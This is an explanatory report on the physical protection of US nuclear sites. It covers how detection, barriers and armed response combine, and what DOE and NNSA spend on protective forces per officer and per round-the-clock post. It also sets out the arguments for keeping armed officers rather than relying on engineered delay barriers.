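# The cost of armed protective forces and the trade-off against engineered delay barriers

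## How detection, barriers and armed response work together

Physical protection is the part of nuclear security meant to keep intruders away from nuclear material and from equipment whose destruction would release radiation. In the United States, two agencies oversee most of it. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the laboratories and plants that make and store material for nuclear weapons, and its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) manages the weapons complex. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian power reactors and fuel plants. Both kinds of site rely on a protective force, the armed, uniformed officers who guard the site and respond to attacks. Both also rely on engineered delay: walls, doors, vaults, fences and dispensed materials that slow an intruder's progress toward a target.

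A site pays its officers around the clock, every year, but most of the cost of a wall comes in the year it is built. The protective force is the largest single item in the weapons complex's physical security budget, and for decades officials and engineers have disagreed about whether the money would be better spent on stronger barriers, on consolidating into fewer sites, or on mounted guns that an officer fires from a control room. Operators of commercial data centers that hold valuable AI models now face a similar choice. How far one kind of spending can replace another depends on how detection, barriers and armed response work together.

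### What the sites protect, and against whom

The strictest rules apply to material that a thief could turn into a bomb with the least further work. NRC's *Categories of special nuclear material* sorts plutonium and enriched uranium by "strategic significance", meaning potential for use in weapons: high for Category I, moderate for Category II and low for Category III. The category depends on quantity as well as type. NRC's *Safeguard Categories of SNM*, an archived page from 2008, starts Category I at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to at least 20 percent. For fresh uranium-233, NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* starts Category I at 2 kilograms and Category II just above 500 grams. DOE's security order, *Safeguards and Security Program* (approved in August 2026), requires a site to consider whether attackers could gather several lower-category quantities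 into a higher-category one and, if so, to protect them at the higher category's level.

Such material sits inside nested zones, which Yadav, Prescott and colleagues (2019) describe for a power plant in *Current Challenges, Constraints and Recommendations for Reducing Cost of Physical Security*. The protected area is the fenced zone around the important buildings. Its boundary has sensors, cameras and an alarm system, and only authorized people may enter. The protected area contains vital areas, which hold equipment the plant needs for safety, and material access areas, where the concern is theft and the controls are even tighter.

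No site can prepare for every conceivable attack, so the authorities describe the attackers it must be able to defeat. This description, called the design basis threat, covers whether the attackers are outsiders, insiders or both together, what they can do and how they might attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* calls it the maximum severity of attack that a plant's security force must be able to repel. The NRC bases its version on assessments of real terrorist groups and keeps the details secret. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a page from the reactor industry's association, NEI, describes the attackers in outline as a trained paramilitary force with automatic weapons and explosives. The NNSA still starts its planning from the design basis threat under the 2026 order, while DOE's other offices now work from threats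 specific to each site.

The design basis threat drives the cost of both officers and barriers. The assumed number of attackers determines how many officers a site needs, and their assumed tools determine how long a given barrier will hold. When the authorities revise the design basis threat, a previously adequate system may become inadequate without any change at the site.

### Detection, delay and response

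*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) describes the standard model, which Sandia National Laboratories had by then used for about 30 years. The security system has to detect intruders, delay them and respond to them before they complete their task.

Detection begins when a sensor reacts to something unusual and signals an alarm station. It is complete when a person there has looked at the evidence, usually a camera picture, and judged the alarm to be real. An alarm that nobody has assessed does not count as a detection, because a stray animal can also trip a fence sensor. Assessment needs to be fast as well as accurate, because the intruders keep moving while it takes place.

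Delay helps the response only if it comes after detection. If an intruder spends an hour getting through a wall that nobody is watching, no officer is called during that hour, so the wall has not helped the response. Whitehead and colleagues acknowledge that a formidable wall may still deter some people from trying, but they leave deterrence out of the analysis because nobody can measure it. They also warn against treating the absence of attacks as proof that a system works.

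Response is everything the protective force does after the alarm. The response time runs from the first alarm until enough armed officers are in position to stop the intruders, so it includes assessing the alarm, alerting the officers, collecting equipment and travelling. The defence can succeed only if, at the first reliable alarm, the intruders still need longer than the response time to finish.

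This condition divides any route to the target in two. Up to a certain sensor, an alarm still leaves the officers time to arrive; beyond it, an alarm comes too late to stop the intruders from finishing. Engineers call that last useful sensor the critical detection point. The probability of interruption, written P<sub>I</sub>, is the chance that the system detects the intruders at or before it. If the useful sensors work independently and catch an intruder with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>k</sub>, then

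P<sub>I</sub> = 1 − (1 − p<sub>1</sub>)(1 − p<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − p<sub>k</sub>).

Whitehead and colleagues prefer this measure to two simpler ones: total delay, which does not account for whether anyone knows the intruders are there, and the overall chance of detection, which leaves out whether they are detected in time.

Arriving is only half of the task. Interruption means that officers reach the intruders before they finish, and neutralization means that the officers then defeat them, whether by capturing them, killing them or driving them off. The probability of neutralization, P<sub>N</sub>, is the share of such fights that the officers would win if the same fight took place many times from the same starting conditions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course for nuclear security staff, combines the two:

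P<sub>E</sub> = P<sub>I</sub> × P<sub>N</sub>,

where P<sub>E</sub> is system effectiveness, the chance that the system as a whole defeats the attack. A site's overall score is that of its worst route, not its average one. Money spent on a route that is already strong therefore buys nothing until the weakest has caught up.

The formula is a simplification, and the course's own slides describe the classroom method of calculating P<sub>E</sub> from a path model as "now-discredited". In practice, analysts write out a whole attack in detail and simulate it, because the circumstances in which officers arrive also affect how the fight goes. The formula is still a useful guide to what each kind of spending can and cannot achieve.

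### An invented example

An imaginary storage building has one sensor, on its outer door. The numbers here are made up. Once the door alarm sounds, intruders need 6 more minutes to finish. The response time is 8 minutes, so the officers arrive 2 minutes late, and P<sub>I</sub> is zero however good the sensor is.

| Change to the site | Intruders' time left at first alarm | Response time | Officers arrive |
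|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes late |
| Stronger vault behind the door | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes early |
| New sensor at the fence | 9 minutes | 8 minutes | 1 minute early |
| Officers posted closer | 6 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 minute early |
| Extra barrier in front of the only sensor | 6 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes late |

The vault, the fence sensor and the closer post all solve the problem, but their costs differ. The vault's cost is mostly construction. The sensor needs maintenance and someone to assess its alarms. The closer post, if it is an additional one, requires wages for as long as the site operates. The barrier in front of the sensor may cost as much as the vault but does nothing to solve the problem.

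Suppose that each sensor catches an intruder 9 times in 10. Any one of the working repairs brings P<sub>I</sub> to 0.9. With the fence sensor alone, the door alarm comes too late to help. If the vault is added as well, both alarms come in time, and P<sub>I</sub> rises to 1 − (0.1 × 0.1), or 0.99. Delay and detection reinforce each other, which is one reason designers dislike pricing them separately.

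Effectiveness also depends on whether the officers win the fight once they arrive. If they would win 9 fights in 10, the site with a single repair has an effectiveness of 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If the attackers outnumber them and they would win only 3 in 10, effectiveness falls to 0.27. Adding the second repair raises it to about 0.30, which is the limit because effectiveness cannot exceed P<sub>N</sub>, even with a perfect P<sub>I</sub>.

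Delay can increase the number of officers who reach the fight in time. Officers start from different places and arrive at different times, and the simple calculation that Sandia National Laboratories taught for P<sub>N</sub> uses those arrival times as an input. A few more minutes of delay may let officers from the far side of the site join the fight, but only if the site employs them. Delay is therefore a good substitute for stationing officers close by, but a much poorer substitute for employing enough of them.

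A site has little freedom to trade armed responders for barriers, or the reverse, when its regulator prescribes a list of measures, and more when the regulator requires a result. In June 2026, NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed moving reactor and nuclear material security from prescribed measures towards required results, and the DOE order of August describes a similar shift.

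### How sites test the system

Sites can test sensors and barriers one at a time, but the outcome of a fight between guards and attackers is much harder to measure. Methods for estimating the probability of neutralization (P<sub>N</sub>) include, in order of increasing accuracy and cost, expert opinion, simple calculation, computer simulation and live exercises. In 2007, Whitehead and colleagues found that none of these methods was an accepted standard.

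The most realistic of these is the force-on-force exercise, a mock attack on a working site. NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* describes how the agency has run them at power plants. A mock adversary force, trained to the agency's standards, attacks within the limits of the design basis threat, while the plant's officers try to keep it away from key equipment. The plant gets advance notice of the date, both for safety and because it needs one set of officers for the exercise and another to guard the plant. The NRC began these inspections in 1991 and held them at each site about once every eight years. After September 11, 2001, it moved to a three-year cycle, and plants hold their own exercises in the years between.

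Exercises expose mistakes that no calculation would, but they measure P<sub>N</sub> poorly. P<sub>N</sub> is defined over many repetitions of the same fight, while a plant stages only a few exercises, each under different circumstances. American nuclear sites therefore combine exercises with simulations.

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved a plan to end agency-led mock attacks by 2028, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Plants must still hold the exercises, but they will lead their own while the NRC observes and still chooses the target. The agency also keeps the power to review and approve the scenarios, according to its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). It will stop labelling outcomes "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor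 office, told Nuclear News that without the labels both sides concentrate on what they can learn. That may well be true, but anyone comparing results at plants with different numbers of guards will have fewer clear verdicts to work with, and most of the details were already secret.

### What officers do on an ordinary day

Almost all of a protective force's hours pass without an attack. DOE's *Safeguards and Security*, the fiscal 2025 budget request for the department's science laboratories, lists duties that include access control, random inspections for prohibited articles, alarm monitoring, emergency response and readiness tests. Yadav and colleagues also list fixed observation posts, foot patrols and vehicle patrols at power plants.

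Much of this work happens at the gates. People arriving for a shift have to prove their identity, and someone has to check them and their packages for weapons, explosives and tools. Machines can do some of the checking, but anyone a machine rejects needs a second inspection. Searches on the way out matter too, because a thief may be an employee who is allowed inside, and a thick vault wall does little to stop someone whose job includes opening the vault. The NRC for this reason requires detectors for nuclear material at the exits of Category I fuel facilities.

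Other duties come from the equipment. Cameras now provide the first look at most perimeter alarms, with officers in towers and on patrol as a backup, but an operator still has to watch the screens and decide. When a sensor or barrier is out of service, the site needs a compensatory measure, usually an extra officer posted in its place. New technology can therefore add to the guards' workload if it breaks down often. However, cameras and sensors do some things better than people. Whitehead and colleagues rate the chance that a guard at a post or on patrol will notice an intrusion as typically low.

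A stronger barrier mainly reduces the need to keep officers close enough to the target to arrive in time. If a site has posted officers beside a building only because the building would not delay intruders for long, strengthening the building may let the site withdraw them. The site will still need people to search bags at the gate and assess alarms through the night, and enough officers on shift to defeat an attack.

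## What armed protective forces cost per year, per officer and per post

Withdrawing officers from a building saves money only if the site then employs fewer officers, and the amount saved depends on what a post costs. DOE's budget requests give a yearly amount for guards and an approximate number of officers, but not the cost of a post. That can be estimated from the two figures and some assumptions about working hours.

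### The weapons complex's guard budget

NNSA pays for guards, alarms, fences and security clearances through a program called Defense Nuclear Security. It requested $1.31 billion for the program for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. Guards account for $689.1 million, or 53 percent, of the request. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. Congress enacted the figures for 2025 and 2026, NNSA requested those for 2027, and it projected those for 2031.

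| Budget line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective Forces | 544.7 | 666.0 | 689.1 | 770.1 |
| Physical Security Systems | 190.1 | 235.4 | 251.4 | 258.4 |
| Security Program Operations and Planning | 106.2 | 123.4 | 155.0 | 160.9 |
| Personnel Security | 63.6 | 76.8 | 83.0 | 89.4 |
| Nuclear Material Control and Accountability | 53.4 | 63.8 | 65.0 | 66.5 |
| Information Security | 72.1 | 80.0 | 62.3 | 68.2 |
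| Construction | 54.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,084.1 | 1,245.4 | 1,305.8 | 1,413.4 |

NNSA plans to spend $2.74 on guards in 2027 for every dollar it spends on Physical Security Systems. The budget tables don't show the split between guards and barriers, because the department does not list barriers separately. The systems line also covers intrusion sensors, access control, defenses against drones, dogs that detect explosives, and a new security computer system called Caerus that will replace an aging one called Argus. Some engineered delay is budgeted outside security. The Uranium Processing Facility at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, a $10.35 billion project, belongs to the weapons production budget, so the cost of any delay its walls provide counts as production spending.

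Between 2027 and 2031, the guard budget is projected to grow by about 2.8 percent a year and the systems budget by only 0.7 percent. Guards account for three-quarters of the security program's growth over that period. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the guard budget will be about 3 percent larger in real terms by 2031 and the systems budget about 5 percent smaller. The security program's total rises by 2 percent a year, almost exactly the same rate as the total for NNSA as a whole in the Department of Energy's overview of the agency. This suggests a planning formula more than an estimate of what the sites will need.

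Guards are still a minor expense for the weapons program as a whole, at 2.5 percent of the $27.4 billion that NNSA requested for weapons activities in 2027. That request is 35 percent above the 2026 level, while the request for security is up by less than 5 percent. Although a manager trying to reduce the security budget has to start with guards, the weapons program has much larger expenses to consider first when reducing its overall cost.

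### How much of the 2026 increase came from Savannah River

The guard line rose by $121.3 million, or 22 percent, between 2025 and 2026. Most of the increase came from a change in who pays for guards at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear materials complex in South Carolina. NNSA took over management of the site, and responsibility for most of its guards, from DOE's Office of Environmental Management, which cleans up the department's old weapons sites.

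The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* attributes "a significant portion" of the rise in NNSA's security budget to this transfer but gives no number. The Environmental Management volume of the department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) shows that the cleanup office's spending on guards at Savannah River fell from $105.5 million in 2025 to $24.1 million in 2026. This $81.4 million drop equals about two-thirds of the increase in NNSA's budget line for guards.

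That leaves roughly $40 million. Some of it reflects a second transfer, in which NNSA's security program took over the cost of posts and patrols at K-Area, a complex within Savannah River, from the agency's nonproliferation program. The Department of Energy gives no separate figure for those posts. It attributes the rest to higher labor rates and new work, such as making plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons.

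The 22 percent jump mostly reflects a transfer between two offices of the same department, NNSA and the cleanup office, so it is weak evidence that guards are becoming unaffordable. Together, the two offices spent $745.3 million on guards in 2025 and have $781.7 million for 2026, a rise of 4.9 percent. Their requests for 2027 total $810.2 million, a further 3.6 percent. If prices are rising by about 3 percent a year, real growth was close to 2 percent in 2026 and will be under 1 percent in 2027.

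### Guards and security in the rest of the department

Three other DOE offices have their own sizeable security budgets: the cleanup office; the Office of Science, which runs research laboratories; and the Office of Nuclear Energy, which pays for security across the Idaho site. Adding these budgets to NNSA's total requires some care.

These security budgets need adjusting before they are compared or added. NNSA budgets for cybersecurity separately from Defense Nuclear Security, while the cleanup office includes it in its security total. The cleanup office requested $291.5 million for security in 2027, including $89.3 million for cybersecurity, which leaves $202.2 million to compare with NNSA's program. Adding the cleanup office's 2025 figures to NNSA's 2026 figures counts $81.4 million for guards at Savannah River twice. The same $160 million for Idaho appears twice in the Department of Energy's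 department-wide table for 2027, once under nuclear energy and once in a summary of defense spending.

| Program, 2027 request | Security (millions of dollars) | Of which guards |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA, Defense Nuclear Security | 1,305.8 | 689.1 |
| Environmental Management, without cybersecurity | 202.2 | 121.1 |
| Office of Science | 202.5 | no separate figure |
| Idaho site | 160.0 | no separate figure |
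| Total | 1,870.5 | at least 810.2 |

The total of $1.87 billion could be somewhat too high, because the department-wide table gives only one number each for Science and Idaho, and either may include some cybersecurity. The total excludes the Secure Transportation Asset, the NNSA program that moves weapons and nuclear material by road under armed escort. That program has a separate request of $587.1 million, much of it for vehicles, and its agents do not fill posts at fixed sites.

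Guards account for 60 percent of the cleanup office's security budget, excluding cybersecurity, which is slightly more than their share at NNSA. More than half of that guard money, $66.0 million, goes to the Hanford site in Washington State. Idaho's budget stays at $160 million a year from 2025 to 2027. At 3 percent annual inflation, that amount would buy about 6 percent less in 2027 than in 2025. A site with a flat budget has to cut guard hours, spend less on equipment or work more efficiently.

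### Cost per officer

The Department of Energy says NNSA employs "more than 2,200" protective force officers. Dividing the 2027 guard line by 2,200 gives about $313,000 per officer. The actual average should be lower because there are more than 2,200 officers.

This is far more than an officer earns. The guard line also covers specialized training, performance tests, weapons, ammunition, vehicles and facilities. Some of these expenses vary from year to year. The 2026 request included money to replace armored vehicles at several sites, and the 2026 and 2027 requests both included improvements to shooting ranges.

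The Secure Transportation Asset's budget request gives a rough idea of how much of the $313,000 goes to the officers themselves. The 2027 request includes $109.2 million in pay and benefits for the equivalent of 506 full-time employees, or about $216,000 each, including overtime and relocation. The comparison is loose because these are federal employees and include pilots and support staff as well as armed agents, whereas contractors employ the guards at NNSA's sites. If guards' pay and benefits cost about the same, they would make up a little over two-thirds of the $313,000, and training, equipment and facilities would make up the rest.

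The number of officers is a larger source of uncertainty. The budget requests for 2026 and 2027 both put the force at "more than 2,200", even though NNSA was taking over most of Savannah River's guards in between. The department may have carried an old number forward. If the 2,200 officers are those NNSA employed before the transfer, the 2025 budget is the right one to divide, and the average is about $248,000 per officer.

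A smaller error makes the average too low. Outside customers who use the laboratories and plants pay part of the security bill, and NNSA expects $52.6 million from them in 2027, about half of it at Sandia National Laboratories. Some of that money may pay for officers whom the budget line does not cover, but even if all of it did, the average would rise only to about $337,000. An NNSA officer probably costs between $250,000 and $313,000 a year. The upper figure is based on the most recent budget, and the lower one depends on a guess about when the force was last counted.

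### From one officer to one post

A post is a position that someone must fill during set hours. A post filled 24 hours a day, all year, needs several employees, and that number is called the staffing factor.

A year has 8,760 hours. A full-time job at 40 hours a week has 2,080. Even if no officer ever took a day off, one post would therefore need 8,760 ÷ 2,080, or 4.2 employees. Real officers take leave, and they spend paid hours at the range, in class and in exercises, when they cannot stand at a post. If L is an officer's yearly hours of leave and T the yearly hours of training, the staffing factor F is

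F = 8,760 ÷ (2,080 − L − T).

DOE's budget requests do not give L or T, so the following values are only an illustration. Suppose an officer takes 160 hours of vacation and sick leave, has 88 hours off for the 11 federal holidays, and spends 80 hours on training and tests. That leaves 1,752 hours for the post, and the staffing factor is exactly 5.

The factor usually ranges from four to five, but four may be too low. With four officers to a post, each would have to stand there for 2,190 hours a year, which is 110 hours more than a standard full-time year, even before allowing for leave or training. A site can therefore run a post with four people only if they regularly work overtime. The site still pays for all the hours, but it pays fewer people for more hours each.

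At the upper limit of $313,000 per officer, a round-the-clock post costs about $1.25 million a year with four officers and almost $1.6 million with five, or between $143 and $179 per hour of coverage. If the lower estimate of $248,000 per officer is right, the annual cost is between $1.0 million and $1.2 million.

Many posts are not open all the time, and some need more than one person. The table applies the same hourly costs to a few invented examples.

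| Post | Hours of work a year | Officers needed | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, always on duty | 8,760 | 4 to 5 | $1.25 to $1.6 million |
| Patrol of two officers, always on duty | 17,520 | 8 to 10 | $2.5 to $3.1 million |
| One officer, 12 hours every day | 4,380 | 2 to 2.5 | $630,000 to $780,000 |
| Gate open 10 hours a day, 250 days a year | 2,500 | 1.1 to 1.4 | $360,000 to $450,000 |

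The hours a post must be staffed matter when a site looks for savings. A gate that opens only on working days costs less than a third as much as a post staffed through nights, weekends and holidays, so two sites with the same number of posts may have very different payrolls.

If every officer spent one more 40-hour week a year in training, the staffing factor in the example would rise from 5.0 to about 5.1, because colleagues would have to cover the missing hours. At average cost, that would add roughly $37,000 a year to each round-the-clock post, not counting ammunition, and about $16 million a year across the whole NNSA force. Shift handovers also add paid time. If officers on three daily shifts each arrive 15 minutes early to collect their weapons and hear a briefing, the post needs 274 more paid hours a year, an increase of 3 percent.

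The multiplication simplifies in two ways. First, it assumes every officer fills a post, although some may supervise or teach full time. If one in ten does, fewer people cover the posts, and each post's share of the total is larger. Second, it combines an average cost with a staffing factor from an example. The average already includes any overtime the officers worked, so the factor should match their actual hours, which NNSA does not publish. The result is accurate enough to distinguish a $1 million decision from a $10 million one, but a site choosing between a post and a barrier of similar lifetime cost needs its own payroll figures. Power reactors and commercial data centers can use the same method with their own pay and training costs.

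### Guard costs since the 1990s

Concern about the cost of guards dates back at least to the 1990s, when DOE's inspector general audited how efficiently the department used them. Officials pointed to a 17 percent budget reduction. Prices rose by about 3 percent a year in that decade, so if the officials did not adjust for inflation, the real reduction was larger. But a smaller budget is weak evidence of efficiency, because a site can spend less either by filling the same posts with fewer paid hours, which is more efficient, or by closing posts, which may be sensible or may only reduce protection. Data on hours worked per post would have distinguished between these.

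The attacks of September 11, 2001, pushed costs up again because sites suddenly needed more guard hours. New officers need clearances and training before they can start, so much of the extra work fell to existing officers. At Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, the extra hours came to 281,739 and cost $13.3 million. Covering that many hours in a year would take about 161 officers, each spending 1,752 hours at a post.

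The Pantex figures work out to $47 per hour of overtime. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 80 percent since 2002, so that is about $85 in today's money, compared with $143 to $179 for an average hour of coverage. Overtime costs less because the site has already paid for the officer's training, equipment and most benefits. This makes it an attractive way to fill a new post quickly, but people can work only so many extra hours before the site has to hire, so the overtime rate is a poor guide to the cost of a permanent post.

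In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, counted over 2,300 contractor guards at six DOE sites with Category I material. NNSA's current figure is more than 2,200, but it includes places that were not among the six, and some of the six were outside NNSA. The counts therefore cannot be used to tell whether the force has grown or shrunk, though they suggest that the department has been paying for a force of about this size for a long time, through several changes in the design basis threat.

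The cost per officer is easier to trace in recent years, and pay is a large part of it. The department lists higher labor rates among the reasons for increases in its guard budget in both 2026 and 2027. The Secure Transportation Asset program has struggled to replace agents who leave, and in 2026 it added a 10 percent salary supplement on top of a 3.8 percent raise for law enforcement officers. New agents can also receive a 25 percent recruitment bonus when they finish training. The program's pay and benefits per full-time job rise from about $178,000 in the 2025 budget to $216,000 in the 2027 request. With inflation at 3 percent a year, that is a real increase of about 14 percent in two years, even though the program expects to employ more junior staff on lower pay. Guards at fixed sites work under different contracts and may not see raises of that size, but a site that relies on them is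 still exposed to changes in the labor market every year it operates.

### What a site saves by cutting one post

Removing one post saves less than the average cost of a post, because the average includes costs that remain after the post is removed. The site saves the pay and benefits of four or five officers, their personal equipment, and the ammunition and class time they would have used. It still needs its shooting range, armory and instructors, runs the same exercises, and keeps the same commanders on each shift.

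Removing a round-the-clock post avoids roughly $860,000 to $1.1 million a year if pay and benefits come to $216,000 per officer, as they do for the transport program. If the site had been filling the post with overtime, it saves only the overtime, about $740,000 a year at the Pantex rate in today's money. Using the full average cost per post, $1.25 million to $1.6 million, would overstate the saving by around 45 percent in the first case and by more in the second. Any calculation of how quickly a barrier pays for itself should start from these smaller savings.

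Closing many posts at once saves more per post than closing one. If a site closes a single post beside a building, it still pays for the patrol that passes it, the supervisor who visits it and the vehicle they drive. Closing a whole guarded area may remove all of these, and if the site no longer holds material that requires an armed force of that kind, it can close the range and the armory too. The saving per post then approaches the full average cost of a post. Adding a post costs little while the existing range and instructors have spare capacity, but much more once the site has to build another range or hire more instructors.

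Timing also affects the saving. A site with a stable workload has to wait for officers to leave, move them to other duties or lay them off before its payroll shrinks. Most NNSA sites are in a different position, because the agency expects security work to grow with pit production at Los Alamos and Savannah River and with the opening of the Uranium Processing Facility. At these sites, replacing a post with a barrier is more likely to avoid the need to recruit, clear and train four or five new officers. The guard budget may still rise after such a project, but more slowly than it would have without the barrier, so the saving is hard to find in the accounts.

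## The case for spending on armed officers

Replacing a round-the-clock post with a barrier can save a site about $1 million a year, so the case for keeping the officers has to rest on something they provide that the barrier cannot. Much of that case appears in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Protective Forces at the Department of Energy* (2011), the record of a March 2010 hearing. The witnesses were Glenn Podonsky, who ran DOE's office for security policy and oversight; Eugene Aloise, a director at GAO; and Mike Stumbo, a Pantex officer and president of a council of guards' unions. The unions' members stood to gain directly from more spending on officers.

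None of them opposed barriers. DOE was buying barriers, sensors and hardened positions at the time, and Podonsky called security technology a "force multiplier", meant to strengthen the officers, not replace them. On this view, officers should be funded first, and equipment is worth buying when it makes them more effective.

### What officers do that barriers cannot

A barrier only delays intruders, and someone still has to stop them. If they reach the material, DOE requires officers to recapture it on the site or recover it elsewhere. Longer delays make this less likely but don't help once the material is gone. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) counted 447 officers in the grade that trains for recapture and recovery, about a fifth of the unionized force at the six sites it studied. The table gives GAO's figures for September 2008 and leaves out 74 people in other jobs, such as trainers and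 alarm operators.

| Grade | Main duty | Officers | Yearly fitness test | Top hourly pay, by site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Officer | Unarmed work, such as checking badges | 110 | None | $18.81 to $22.74 |
| Security Police Officer I | Defending fixed posts | 802 | Half a mile in 4:40, 40-yard dash in 8.5 seconds | $22.69 to $23.41 |
| Security Police Officer II | Mobile response | 906 | One mile in 8:30, 40-yard dash in 8 seconds | $22.64 to $25.14 |
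| Security Police Officer III | Mobile response, recapture and recovery | 447 | Same as grade II | $23.64 to $26.11 |

Someone also has to do the daily searches, patrols and alarm checks, however strong the barriers are. At Savannah River, 26 officers hold state police powers and cover a 310-square-mile site that includes public highways.

But a site does not have to arm everyone who does this work, though fewer than 5 percent of the officers GAO counted held unarmed positions. At Savannah River, the top pay rate for a grade II officer was 32 percent above the unarmed rate, while at Pantex the gap was under 7 percent. Unarmed officers also need no firearms training. The daily work is therefore a good reason to employ people, but a weaker reason to pay all of them to be ready for combat.

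### Moving officers when threats and missions change

A stronger argument for officers is that a site can adjust their number when the threat it must plan for changes. DOE changed its design basis threat in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2008, and not always in the same direction. The 2008 version generally assumed fewer and less capable attackers than the 2005 version, GAO found, and most sites stopped working toward the 2005 requirements. A site that had already built walls for the 2005 threat could not get its money back, but one that had hired officers could at least shrink its force by not replacing those who left.

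Suppose a barrier costs $10 million and saves $1 million a year by replacing one guard post. Ignoring interest, it pays for itself in ten years. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that a new threat or mission makes the barrier useless, its expected working life is also about ten years, so on average the site only breaks even. If the chance is 3 percent, the expected life is about 33 years, and the barrier saves on average about three times what it cost.

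The true chance is probably closer to the lower figure for a building with a settled purpose. If the assumed threat is revised, a wall may delay attackers for less time than planned, but it rarely becomes worthless. A change of mission can make a vault worthless for security, because its contents may move elsewhere. The case for officers is therefore strongest where it is not yet settled what a site will store, or for how long. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has campaigned for fewer sites, reasoned similarly in 2001. It later reminded DOE that it had recommended a larger protective force until the department consolidated its material.

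Construction is also slow. NNSA approved the cost and schedule of the Uranium Processing Facility in March 2018 and now expects to finish it in January 2032. The Department of Energy has to secure more than 6,000 buildings across the weapons complex, and an expansion of its Kansas City plant will add to that work. A manager can move an officer from one building to another in a day. A newly hired officer needs a basic course of 9 to 16 weeks, and the security clearance adds more time.

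Drones only partly support this argument. The threat arrived faster than anyone could alter buildings, but retrained guards alone would not have been enough to meet it. The 2027 request includes "substantial investments" in defenses against drones, and much of that money is for equipment. That equipment still needs operators, and the program that transports nuclear weapons now pays its drone-defense operators from its staff budget.

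DOE has also found it easier to cut its guard force than to expand it. Podonsky told the senators that DOE's guards were essentially industrial gate guards when the department was created, that the department built up their combat skills in the 1980s, and that it cut their numbers after the Cold War. By 1997, DOE had warned in a report that the force was aging and overtime was rising. DOE had therefore already cut the force when overtime surged in 2001.

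### The tactical response force

DOE's largest attempt to adapt its officers began with a classified review in 2004. The review found that the protective forces had focused more on routine security and keeping order than on preparing to fight a paramilitary attacker. It recommended replacing a largely static defense with small units that could maneuver and fight together. DOE first called this plan the "elite force" and later the Tactical Response Force, and wrote it into policy in 2005. GAO summed up the required skill as the ability to "move, shoot, and communicate" as a unit.

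Training a unit is more expensive than training individuals because its members have to leave their posts at the same time. The new policy therefore called for relief shifts to cover for them. One site also built new training facilities and hired a dedicated training staff.

Managers of the agents who guard nuclear shipments told GAO that the agents spend about a third of their time in training. If officers at a fixed site did the same, each would have about 1,140 hours a year left for a post, after the leave and holidays assumed in the earlier staffing example. The staffing factor would rise from 5 to 7.7. At $216,000 per officer in pay and benefits, each round-the-clock post would cost roughly $580,000 more a year. This is an upper limit on the cost of military-style readiness for officers who also have to stand guard, because they do not need to learn to drive trucks in convoy.

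The change was also slow. NNSA's sites received no dedicated money for the new training until fiscal 2009 and did not expect to finish it until the end of fiscal 2011, more than six years after the policy began. Some sites issued new weapons before adequately training officers to use them. Retraining a whole force can take as long as a construction project, even though moving one officer takes a day. The flexibility argument is therefore much stronger for moving trained officers between posts than for changing what they are trained to do.

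Podonsky wrote that the department had made progress "at considerable cost". According to GAO, combined spending on guards and physical security systems rose almost 60 percent in real terms between 2001 and 2008, to $862 million. That is about 7 percent a year, far faster than the recent growth in NNSA's guard budget. Guards accounted for slightly more than half of the 2008 total. DOE never published the cost of the tactical response force, and the increase can't be used in its place because it also paid for equipment and for work unrelated to the new model.

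### Fitness standards and careers

Under the new policy, DOE also ended an exception that had let Grade II officers hired before 2000 keep their grade while meeting the easier defensive standard. It required all new recruits to meet the tougher offensive standard. Officers who could no longer pass could "fall back" to a less demanding job, if one was open, often at lower pay.

Many officers had no other position to fall back on. GAO found only 110 unarmed positions at the six sites, and a contractor's official and a union representative said that sites had eliminated some unarmed positions to save money. Stumbo told the senators that the job takes the best 20 years of an officer's life, that knees and ankles then begin to fail, and that officers start to wonder whether to stay after about ten years. POGO (2007) called the work "a young man's game" and urged DOE to provide a retirement plan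 for people who had served 20 years or more.

Most new officers had no pension with guaranteed monthly payments. In 2008 only two of the six sites offered one to new recruits, and one of those two closed its plan to new recruits the following year. The other four sites offered retirement savings accounts, whose value depends on contributions and on the markets.

The cost of an early pension can be estimated from the federal system. In 2008 the government paid an average of 11.2 percent of basic pay for an ordinary federal pension and 24.9 percent for the early-retirement version, according to estimates that the Office of Personnel Management gave GAO. An officer at $24 an hour earned about $50,000 in basic pay, so early retirement would have cost about $6,800 more a year. For all 2,339 unionized officers, the added cost would have been $16 million a year, or less than 4 percent of what DOE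 then spent on guards. Site contractors could have faced different costs, and officers with past service would have added a one-time expense. Still, the cost is small enough to suggest that DOE could have paid for both a more physically demanding force and a reasonable retirement.

Instead, a joint group of officials and union leaders wrote 29 recommendations in 2009. Fourteen cost little or nothing, including better fitness programs and a review of which posts needed the offensive standard. The other 15 needed new money or contract changes, including pensions that officers could carry between sites, a retraining fund, and temporary pay protection for people moving to lower grades. In January 2010, GAO judged that progress had been limited. By the March hearing, Podonsky counted about 17 as under way, with the hardest ones, on retirement and disability, among those left.

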